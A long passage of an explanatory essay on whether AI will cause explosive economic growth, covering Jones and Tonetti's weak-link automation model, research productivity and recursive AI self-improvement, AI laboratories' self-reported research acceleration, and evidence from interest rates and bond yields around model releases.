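The first row matches Jones and Tonetti's best-known example. Software accounts for about 2% of American output, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1% at their preferred 0.3. AI's ability to write excellent code is therefore not, by itself, a reason to expect explosive growth. However, the calculation excludes any gains from software taking over other tasks, such as driving trucks.

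Jones and Tonetti also suppose that AI does all cognitive work at no cost. They value this work at a third of output and calculate a gain of only 18%. According to Conversable Economist, Jones's essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* gives a gain of 19% when AI replaces half of the economy's inputs, which is consistent with an elasticity of 0.2.

Both figures hold the inputs to other work fixed, which amounts to assuming that the accountants and lawyers AI replaces produce nothing afterwards. If they moved to other work and did it as well as the people already doing it, the 18% would become about 79%. Few accountants could quickly become electricians, so 18% is a better guide to the first few years and 79% to later decades.

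An 18-fold rise in output means growth of 16% a year if it takes 20 years and 6% if it takes 50.

### Estimates of the elasticity between tasks

Nobody has measured this elasticity directly for the whole economy, so Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. Gechert and colleagues' review of many such studies supports an average of 0.3. More recent estimates by Young (0.4 to 0.5) and by Oberfield and Raval (0.5 to 0.7) are higher.

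Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than these figures. When wages rise, firms shift spending between tasks and also give more tasks to machines. The studies measure both responses together, while σ covers only the first. This partly answers the earlier doubt about using capital–labour studies to estimate how easily one task replaces another, because in Jones and Tonetti's model the capital–labour elasticity is the higher of the two. Their value of 0.3 is still lower than the 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues use and the roughly 0.6 in Epoch AI's GATE model.

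Their other evidence is the share of income that goes to the owners of computers and related equipment. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that income share should have kept rising. Instead it rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3%.

That pattern fits an elasticity below one, which makes the share fall as computing gets cheaper. But the rise in the 1990s shows that a second factor matters too, because the share rises when computers take over new tasks. If AI pushed the share far above its old peak and kept it there, that would probably mean that computers were taking over new tasks faster than before, or that the elasticity is higher than Jones and Tonetti think.

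### What automation has added since 1950

Jones and Tonetti use the model to divide past TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = growth common to all tasks + capital's share of income × (growth in machine productivity − growth in human productivity)

For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the figures are roughly 1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. The gap is at least 3 points in every industry Jones and Tonetti study, from 3.2 in agriculture to 9.5 in computers.

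American workers produce far more than they did in 1950, and by the usual measure labour's productivity grew by 2.3% a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, which let people concentrate on fewer tasks. With an elasticity of 0.3, this adds 1.7 ÷ 0.7, or 2.4 points a year. Subtracting that from the 2.3% leaves −0.1%.

People getting better at the tasks themselves explains almost none of the growth. Jones and Tonetti guess, for example, that a graduate today would not be much better at writing essays without a computer than a graduate in 1950. The official figures already count longer schooling separately.

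Jones and Tonetti next imagine that machines had kept improving since 1950 but firms had never given them new tasks. At least 87% of later TFP growth would have disappeared, leaving about 0.2% a year instead of 1.2%. Tractors and looms would have become much better and much cheaper, but would have mattered less and less. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, whereas the actual share in 2023 was 42%. The calculation assumes that inventors would have worked just as hard on machines that could do nothing new, which they accept is unrealistic.

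All of this depends on knowing which tasks machines were doing in each decade, and no official statistics record that. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature, but instead used Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that searches for sources and writes reports. They asked it to do two jobs:

1. List 100 to 150 essential tasks in each industry. People had to be able to do every task in principle, and the task had to exist throughout the period.
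2. Estimate how far firms had automated each task in a given year, using percentages for partial automation.

Averaging the answers gives the share of tasks done by machines. For private business, this share rises from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. The method is rough. For example, the instructions for car manufacturing include a question about the share of "farms" that have automated a task, wording apparently left over from the agriculture version.

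The results are very sensitive to ChatGPT's estimates of how fast tasks moved to machines. If tasks moved only half as fast, the gap between machines and people in private business would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1. The results are less sensitive to the elasticity. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces the gap to 2.2 points, and freezing automation then removes 57% of TFP growth instead of 87%.

In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. They estimated the gap at 5 points or more and found that freezing automation would have removed essentially all TFP growth. Two months later, their estimates were 3 points and 87%. Most productivity growth plausibly came from giving more work to machines that were improving, but there is little reason to trust the exact percentages.

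### Two simulations of the future

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends part of its output on finding ideas, and ideas make machines more productive. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel. They assume people get better at their own tasks by 0.5% a year, a figure they chose by introspection.

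They run the model with two different speeds of machine improvement, and the results are very far apart.

**AI continues past patterns.** In this scenario, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in private business since 1950. Growth starts at 2% a year and reaches only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, income per person is 13% higher than if growth had stayed at its initial rate. Automation accounts for only part of this small acceleration, because Jones and Tonetti also assume that a drag of 0.6 percentage points a year from other causes slowly fades.

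**If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry,** the gap is 9.5 points. The simulation starts with growth of 4.2%, which passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Growth would pass 20% only around 2050, so even in this scenario explosive growth is more than two decades away. Income becomes infinite just before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

Jones and Tonetti regard these as two extremes and expect the truth to lie in between. The computer simulation implies that American growth should already be about 5%, but it is much closer to 2%.

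For each speed, they also vary what happens to the last human tasks. Machines may eventually take over every task, people may keep 3% of tasks forever, or the human share may shrink towards zero without reaching it. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, reports that if past patterns continue, full automation leads to infinite income after about two centuries. If people keep 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. Yet the three paths are almost identical for the next 75 years, so if automation continues at its past pace, whether some jobs will always need a person makes little difference to growth this century.

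The January draft projects that output will be 4% above its initial trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. These figures measure the level of output, not its growth rate. A gain of 19% over 40 years adds less than half a percentage point to average annual growth.

The January simulation also started from a lower growth rate. Jones's February slides show growth rising from 1.4% to 2.4% by 2060. Growth rose more than in the March version, so the gain over the trend was larger. The next table adds the figures from Jones's May 2026 slides.

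| | January draft | March draft | May slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past patterns: income above trend in 2040 | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Past patterns: income above trend in 2060 | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Computer-like economy: growth in 2040 | – | 9.6% | 13% |

The slow path has barely changed between versions, but the fast path moved by more than three percentage points in little more than a month, which is a good reason not to rely on the fast path's dates.

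There is a simple reason why the two simulations differ so much. Jones and Tonetti derive a number, Φ, that measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. Like the sum a + r in the earlier models, it leads to explosive growth when it is above 1. For the computer-like economy Φ is 2.06. For past patterns it is 0.95, and long-run growth is then

growth = Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ) = 0.95 × 1% ÷ 0.05 = 19% a year

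So the slow simulation also ends in very fast growth, but takes an extremely long time to get there. This result is sensitive to Φ, since a value of 0.9 would give long-run growth of 9%, and 0.8 would give 4%. By Jones and Tonetti's rule of thumb for calculating Φ from the data, halving ChatGPT's automation rate would lower Φ to about 0.57 and long-run growth to little more than 1%. Their forecast of a slow start is much more reliable than any conclusion about long-run growth.

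### What the critics add

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) calls the model a reasonable way to measure past automation but doubts that it will change many optimists' minds. An economist could have written it ten years ago, and little in it is specific to AI.

One of Coey's objections is that inventors don't work on all tasks equally. In the model, each new idea improves machines at every task by the same proportion. But if electricians became the main constraint on the economy, their wages would rise sharply and companies would invest heavily in robots that could wire houses. The model omits this response, so its simulated future unfolds too slowly.

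The gap is smaller than it seems, though, because inventors have always had a reason to automate expensive work. Jones and Tonetti's own accounting assumes that firms tend to automate tasks with high labour costs first, and firms still automated only 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. Money doesn't guarantee quick success either. Jones notes that more than 20 years have passed since DARPA, the American military's research agency, held its 2005 race for driverless cars.

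In some other economists' models, bottlenecks exist but matter less. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve as they accumulate data. Even when every task is essential, automation in this model can spread fast enough to outweigh Baumol's cost disease, and capital's share of income rises. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites another model in which an economic singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. Bottlenecks alone therefore don't rule out explosive growth, and the speed of automation matters at least as much.

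Coey also suggests adding digital workers, meaning AI systems that a company can multiply by investing in them. This would change Jones and Tonetti's model less than one might expect, because software that can do a task already counts as capital, and firms can already invest in more of it. More digital accountants would not relieve a shortage of electricians. Digital workers would speed up growth a great deal if they could do the tasks that today's machines can't, but that is an assumption about how capable AI becomes, and adding digital workers to the model doesn't make it more likely to be true.

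A better objection is that people often use AI as a partner, as Coey points out. Jones and Tonetti treat each task as done either by a machine or by a person, and they assume that a person without a machine improves by only 0.5% a year. If an AI assistant helped a nurse look after twice as many patients, the nurse would still be essential, but this weak link would be twice as strong. The 0.5% assumption would then be too low, and so would the limit on growth in an economy that always needs some human work.

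The blogger Bayesian Investor objects that the data contain almost nothing about modern AI, since they end in 2017 for most of the industries, 2021 for agriculture and 2023 for private business. Jones and Tonetti assume in the slow simulation that AI will follow past patterns, so the simulation can't show that it will. They acknowledge this by running a second simulation.

Newer data show no clear break from the past so far. At the historical rate, machines of all kinds would have taken over about 6% of human tasks in the three and a half years to mid-2026. Korinek and colleagues estimate that people were using AI for 1.4% of tasks by then, often with a person still involved. The comparison is rough because the two studies define tasks differently.

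The blogger Bayesian Investor disagrees with Jones and Tonetti mostly about robots. Bayesian Investor expects machines that can do general physical labour as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some work for several decades, such as running a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building or calming a patient with dementia at night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth depends on.

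While people still do some of the work and capital's share of income is steady, income per person in the model grows by roughly 0.5% plus the automation rate divided by 0.7. The table uses this rule to show how fast automation would have to be for explosive growth.

| Share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Time to take over half of them | Growth in income per person |
|---|---|---|
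| 1.7% (private business since 1950) | 41 years | 2.9% |
| 4.2% (computer industry) | 17 years | 6.5% |
| 7% | 10 years | 10.5% |
| 14% | 5 years | 20% |
| 21% | 3.4 years | 30% |

Explosive growth thus requires machines to take over half of the remaining human work every three to five years, several times faster than in the computer industry. This would be possible if robots could do nearly everything by 2030 and companies could build enough of them, and the model would then predict something like the blogger's 30%. Bayesian Investor similarly argues that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link.

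But there is little evidence for such robots. The blogger relies partly on AI's rapid progress on cognitive benchmarks and claims that the pattern extends to physical tasks. Early research on robot dexterity is encouraging, but handling a few objects in a laboratory is much easier than rewiring a house for less than an electrician charges.

Bayesian Investor also attributes the model's slow growth almost entirely to the low elasticity, but the two simulations suggest otherwise. Both use an elasticity of 0.3, yet one produces 2.5% growth in 2075 and the other produces infinite income before 2060, because machines improve at different rates in each.

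### Jones's own view and a test of the model

People who cite Jones as a sceptic often leave out his view, stated in his slides, that growth "could indeed explode — but slowly!" He expects AI to change the world between 2015 and 2045 much more than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also thinks AI may be only the latest in a line of great inventions that keep growth at 2%, though he calls this the pessimistic view. His claim is mainly about timing, since he thinks large gains will come only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

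The same reasoning makes him worry about harm. Every link in a chain has to improve before the chain gets stronger, but breaking one link ruins it. AI that is excellent only at writing software might add little to total output and still help someone attack the financial system. He therefore thinks the dangers may arrive before most of the benefits, and argues that the United States could easily justify spending $100 billion on AI safety.

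Rapid automation alone would not refute the model. If machines took over half of today's human tasks in the next ten years, the simulation based on past patterns would be useless as a forecast, but Jones and Tonetti's equations would correctly predict the faster growth that followed.

Explosive growth would count against the model itself if people were still doing much of the essential work at about their present speed. Suppose AI made the tasks behind half of all costs free, and everyone moved to the other half. At an elasticity of 0.3, output could rise about 2.7-fold, or 10% a year if it took a decade. If output instead grew by 20% a year over that decade, it would rise sixfold, and weak links could not be holding back the economy as much as Jones and Tonetti believe.

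## Whether AI that does research can outrun harder-to-find ideas

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, future growth depends heavily on how fast machines improve. If AI took over the research that improves machines, better AI would speed up the research that produces still better AI, which could push progress well beyond its historical pace. The main reason to doubt this is that steady progress has so far taken more and more research.

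Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured this trend. (The Jones is Charles Jones, Tonetti's co-author.) They calculate

research productivity = growth rate of technology ÷ effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the average earnings of male college graduates. If those graduates earn an average of $100,000, a laboratory that spends $10 million counts as 100 researchers, even if half the money pays for equipment. The table shows results from Bloom and colleagues' 2017 working paper.

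| | Period | Research effort rose by a factor of | Research productivity fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 | 41 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 16 | 23 |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24 | 25 |
| Listed companies | Three decades | 3.8 | 9.2 |

For the whole economy, the growth rate of technology is TFP growth. For chips, it is growth in the number of transistors per chip, which doubled about every two years throughout the period. The two medical rows compare years of life saved with the number of published clinical trials, and the last row uses growth in company sales.

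The figures depend on what counts as research. For chips, the decline ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on how much of each company's spending Bloom and colleagues include. The whole-economy figure counts spending on films and music as research and leaves out research done abroad. But these problems are too small to reverse a 41-fold decline.

Research productivity for the economy as a whole has halved about every 14 years. This counts against the possible objection that new fields offset the decline within older ones, as when semiconductors followed the combustion engine.

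The United States multiplied its research effort by 23, yet TFP growth fell by nearly half, which supports scepticism about explosive growth. A one-time boost to research effort from AI would raise the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. At the response of 0.32 used earlier, permanently tripling research effort would eventually make technology about 42% better than it would otherwise be. Faster growth would last only if research effort kept rising faster than before.

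Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute that ideas have become harder to find. They matched patents to all American companies with employees and found that patents per research dollar rose between 1977 and 2017. A company that increased its research spending by 10% gained about 2.6% more patents at the start of the period and 4.8% more at the end. Companies whose patents grew faster also continued to raise their output per worker faster. Fort and colleagues therefore think other forces have held back growth, perhaps including a weaker spread of ideas between companies.

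Patents cover only some ideas, so evidence from patents doesn't settle the question. If Fort and colleagues are right, AI might find new ideas more easily than Bloom and colleagues' results suggest. But something else would then be slowing growth, and more research might not fix it.

### When research feedback speeds itself up

Growth economists often describe research with an equation like this one:

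growth rate of technology = c × effort^λ × technology^(−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort helps at any one time, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort speeds up progress by 52%. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of technology lowers research productivity by 29%.

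Suppose AI does all the research on AI, and research effort is proportional to the AI's quality. Each doubling of technology then also doubles research effort, and the two together multiply the growth rate of technology by 2^(λ − β). Progress therefore accelerates only if λ is greater than β.

| λ | β | Change in growth rate per doubling | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
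| 0.6 | 0.5 | +7% | 7.5 years |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 10 years |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | −13% | 20 years |

In the first row, technology would become infinite after about 15 years. But even there, the AI has to become a thousand times better before its rate of progress doubles, so crossing the threshold by a small margin would not cause a sudden explosion.

The ratio λ ÷ β is the r from earlier sections, so the loop accelerates if r is above 1. Earlier models could produce explosive growth even with r at 0.32, the value for the whole economy, because the economy kept building machines. Here the amount of computing power is fixed, so research effort can grow only if the AI improves. If r were no higher for AI research than for the whole economy, progress driven only by this loop would slow down.

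*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that AI could automate all research on itself and still make slower and slower progress if ideas got harder to find quickly enough. This contradicts the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. The paper distinguishes automation from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any more people or computing power.

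Fast progress is also poor evidence that such an acceleration has begun. In the equation, tripling c makes progress three times as fast but doesn't change whether it speeds up or slows down afterwards. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a similar model and adds that a laboratory could cross the threshold before anyone noticed an acceleration. If companies learn from one another's improvements, the industry could cross the threshold even if no single company had.

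Research effort may also rise less than AI quality as long as some research tasks still need people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes AI getting more research done with each chip from AI learning to do tasks that only people could do before. If research is limited by the choice of experiments, AI that can choose good ones will help much more than cheaper automated programmers.

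### How strong the loop is in AI research

The return to research looks higher in AI than in the rest of the economy. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that AI software probably improves faster than the number of human researchers grows, which implies that r is above 1. The first AI able to do all AI research could then lead to far more advanced systems within months, even with the same computers.

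Davidson, who worked on that estimate, has since developed a broader model with Halperin and two other economists in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). The model includes several kinds of research that help one another, as when better software helps engineers design better chips, and an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

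The result is striking because so little has to change outside software. But the simulation starts from fully automated software research, so we can't use it to predict whether or when that will happen. As in some of the models mentioned earlier, bottlenecks don't change the outcome if automation spreads fast enough.

Computing power may be the most important bottleneck. AI researchers test most ideas by training models, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research computing went to experiments and other work outside the final training of its products. If a laboratory had a hundred times as many automated researchers but no more chips, the researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

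Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers can replace computing power. In their first model, the two are strong substitutes, so more thinking could make up for fewer experiments. Their second model accounts for the growing computing power needed each year for experiments on the largest AI models. It gives an elasticity of substitution of about zero, meaning that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra chips. The data are too limited to show which model is right, though the second includes a real feature of AI research that the first leaves out.

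Better algorithms may also need more computing power before they are useful. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that past improvements helped large training runs more than small ones. In their extreme example, an AI's capability equals its training compute multiplied by the smaller of its algorithmic quality and its training compute. With 100 units of compute, raising algorithmic quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the laboratory gets more chips. But researchers may have found algorithms that favor large runs because they expected to have more chips each year. If computing power stopped growing, they might look for algorithms that worked well without more of it.

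Money from AI sales could buy the missing chips. That would strengthen the economic loop, but new data centres take time to build. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### A threshold of 15% and an estimate of 9%

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether the loop already sustains itself. Their team includes Halperin, Whitfill and Wu, so it isn't a group of outside critics. The calculation multiplies three numbers:

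1. **The return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power developers need to train a model of a given ability. It has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort, so they set the return at 1.
2. **The effect of better AI on research effort.** Nobody has measured this directly.
3. **The effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

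The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1, which means each extra point on the index must raise research effort by at least 15%. A 15% increase in effort eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, which adds roughly another point to the index, and the cycle repeats.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the newer model would have to raise the company's research productivity by 15%. To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Studies in early 2025 had found no clear gain, and the best models have since improved by 16 points. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would have taken more than a ninefold gain.

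This puts the loop well below the threshold, but the threshold is uncertain. The next table applies their formula to other published estimates of algorithmic progress, with the same growth in research effort.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

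If algorithms improve tenfold each year, a gain of 9% would be enough. However, the fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. That works out at 2 to 4% per point, which is below every threshold in the table.

The average could also hide a recent acceleration. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would average 19% per point, above the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think better AI is having a growing effect on research, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. The evidence supports their conclusion that feedback probably isn't strong enough yet, but it can't show how long that will remain true.

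### What the laboratories report about themselves

AI companies hold the best evidence on this question. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can show what AI systems are able to do, but not how much they speed up AI development. The companies have begun to publish internal figures, but each has products to sell and chooses what to release, and outsiders can't check most of what they publish.

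OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

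eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents can replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach still adds a full day to the total, so the figure doesn't mean OpenAI has quadrupled its research workforce.

Other figures from OpenAI give a better idea of what agents can do. The agents' success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether tasks had succeeded, which is another reason for caution.

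Researchers at OpenAI were also running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But they had much more computing power, so it's unclear from the increase how much the agents contributed. OpenAI says overall progress probably won't keep pace with these measures.

Anthropic's figures raise a similar problem. Cunningham and colleagues cite its report that the code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. They also cite a test of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. The test is more relevant to research feedback than the code figure, because choosing what to try next is a job that agents might leave to people.

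More code doesn't produce a proportional increase in progress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people at Anthropic now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Anthropic describes this as an example of Amdahl's law, under which the steps that aren't sped up limit the whole project, like a weak link. If writing code took 40% of a project's time and AI made it instant, the project would finish only about 1.7 times as fast.

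In August 2026, OpenAI put new security restrictions on work with Astra, its most advanced model. The company's figures show that computing power for experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week, but increased use for other models offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting. This fits the view that computing power is scarce in AI research, though one week at one company is thin evidence.

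None of these figures measures how much AI progress speeds up as AI improves. OpenAI also reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now rising much faster than threefold a year, algorithmic efficiency should be improving faster too. If it isn't, the return to research is lower than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, and the feedback loop is weaker. The companies could settle this by publishing how much computing power their recent models needed, but most of that information is still private.

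### Faster AI progress and faster economic growth

Even a strong feedback loop in AI research might not speed up the economy much. Decades of rapid progress in computer chips lifted American TFP growth only briefly, in the 1990s. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise output across the economy. The research loop needs only the narrow kind. Acemoglu would call improving an algorithm an easy task, because a program can check in minutes whether the new version runs faster. Managing a hospital is a hard task, and AI might stay mediocre at it even after becoming extraordinarily good at improving algorithms.

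Narrow progress could become broad. For example, a system built to improve algorithms might discover how to make AI learn a new job from only a few examples, which would remove much of the difficulty with messy work. But this is an additional assumption that does not follow from the condition that λ exceeds β.

AI's current economic effects are small compared with the gains reported in AI laboratories. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. They may be underestimating a technology that is improving quickly, but their answers show that AI can advance a long way before most companies notice a difference.

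The clearest sign that the research loop had closed would be AI progress that kept accelerating through several generations of models while a laboratory's staff and computing power stayed the same. No company is likely to hold both fixed, but one could run a smaller test by randomly assigning some research teams the newest model and others the previous one, then comparing how much each group improved the company's algorithms. If gains of more than 15% per index point appeared repeatedly and algorithmic efficiency also began to rise faster, research feedback would probably be sustaining itself. If AI did nearly all of a laboratory's research for two years and algorithmic efficiency still only tripled each year, that would be strong evidence against the loop.

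## What interest rates and share prices say about expected growth

Economists and AI laboratories usually lose no money when their growth forecasts turn out wrong, but investors can. How much interest someone will accept on a 30-year bond depends partly on how rich they expect to be in the 2050s, so bond yields may reveal something about expected growth. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, used this idea to argue that investors did not expect AI to transform the economy within 30 years. (EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices already reflect what is known.)

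### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Suppose a teacher earns $50,000 and expects her income to grow by 30% a year. In ten years she would earn about $690,000. If she saved $1,000 today, she would give up money she needs now to have slightly more once she is rich, so she would rather borrow. If most people expected the same, many would want to borrow and few would want to lend, and interest rates would rise until the amount people wanted to borrow matched the amount others were willing to lend.

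Economists summarise this in the Ramsey rule:

real interest rate = impatience + curvature × growth in consumption per person

The real interest rate is the rate after inflation. Impatience is how much people prefer having something now to having it a year later, and the table sets it at 1%. Curvature is how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If it is 1, someone twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much, and if it is 2, a quarter as much.

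| Expected growth per year | Real rate, curvature 0.5 | Real rate, curvature 1 | Real rate, curvature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 6% | 11% |
| 30% | 16% | 31% | 61% |

Fear of catastrophe would also raise rates, since people who expect to die before a bond pays out have little reason to buy it. In the formula, a 2% yearly risk of extinction adds about two percentage points to impatience, and so to the interest rate. High rates could therefore mean that investors expect either explosive growth or catastrophe from AI, and low rates are evidence that they expect neither.

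The formula assumes everyone knows how fast the economy will grow. Uncertainty greatly weakens the effect. Suppose growth is 2% for the next 20 years, then either 2% or 30% for the decade after that. With impatience at 1% and curvature at 1, the 30-year real yield would be as follows.

| Chance of the explosive decade | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
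| 100% | 11.7% |

A 10% chance of explosive growth adds only 0.3 percentage points to the bond's yield. The bond's price depends mostly on the futures in which people are not rich, because that is when they value its payout most. Raising the curvature hardly changes this, because at most investors will treat the bond as worthless if growth explodes. A 10% chance of extinction before the bond matures would have almost the same effect on the yield. Low yields are therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth, though investors could still give it a small chance.

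### Evidence from many countries

Earlier studies had often found that growth and real interest rates were only weakly related. In a longer paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow and colleagues argue that those studies measured real rates badly because they estimated expected inflation from past inflation. Chow and colleagues instead used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. For a larger group of countries, they subtracted professional forecasters' expected inflation from ordinary bond yields. They then compared these real rates with ten-year growth forecasts from a survey covering 89 countries.

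When expected growth rose by one percentage point, the ten-year real rate rose by about half a point on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1 point. At the average, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% would raise real rates by about 15 points.

That last step goes far beyond the data, which support the direction of the effect much better than its size. To remove noisy periods, Chow and colleagues dropped cases in which a country's expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, though they say the results were mostly similar with those cases included. Expected growth also explained at most 27% of the variation in real rates, and only 1 or 2% in many of the regressions. In their 2023 draft, they had not finished a planned test of cause and effect based on patents.

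They also found some evidence that people save more when they expect to live longer. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college, which is another way of investing in the future.

When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They thought this meant that either AI that would transform the economy was unlikely to arrive in that time, or investors were badly underestimating it. The calculation above allows a third explanation, that investors took explosive growth seriously but thought it unlikely.

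### What happens to yields when AI companies release new models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines how US government bond yields moved when investors learned something new about AI. It uses 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, and tracks yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after. The window starts before the release because outside experts often get early access to models.

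Yields fell, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the decline lasted about six weeks after the release. Real yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell.

To check whether this could be due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi picked random dates within the same calendar years and repeated the calculation 5,000 times. In a shorter window of 15 trading days on each side, the result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level even after correcting for the many bonds they examined (p = 0.039), but in the full window it isn't (p = 0.13). A second method, which shifts the yield data in time, gives weaker results for both windows.

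They also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The median forecast date for general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases that looked like good news about AI progress.

The result is only suggestive. More than half of the releases came in 2025, and every trading day of that year falls within 30 trading days of a release. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to separate the overlapping windows, but this assumes that the effects of different releases add together. The result holds when any single release is removed, but removing certain groups of two or three makes it statistically insignificant.

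The direction is also the opposite of what the Ramsey rule predicts for good news about growth. Taken literally, with curvature at 2, the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Thirty releases would then have removed about 1.5 points, or most of the usual 2%. Alternatively, each release could have lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Neither is easy to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations:

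- AI may enrich people who own shares while the households that buy safe bonds expect lower wages, and so save more.
- Wealthy people save a larger part of their gains, and some of those savings go into bonds.
- Faster growth would bring in more tax, which makes government debt safer. But the cost of insuring against an American default hardly moved around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

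The first two seriously weaken the argument from low yields. If good news about AI can lower interest rates by changing who gets the gains, low rates don't show that investors expect slow growth.

The results may also depend on which releases are studied. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fall around releases of closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, but rise around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. All four companies in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample keep their leading models closed, so their study may have missed how yields respond to open releases.

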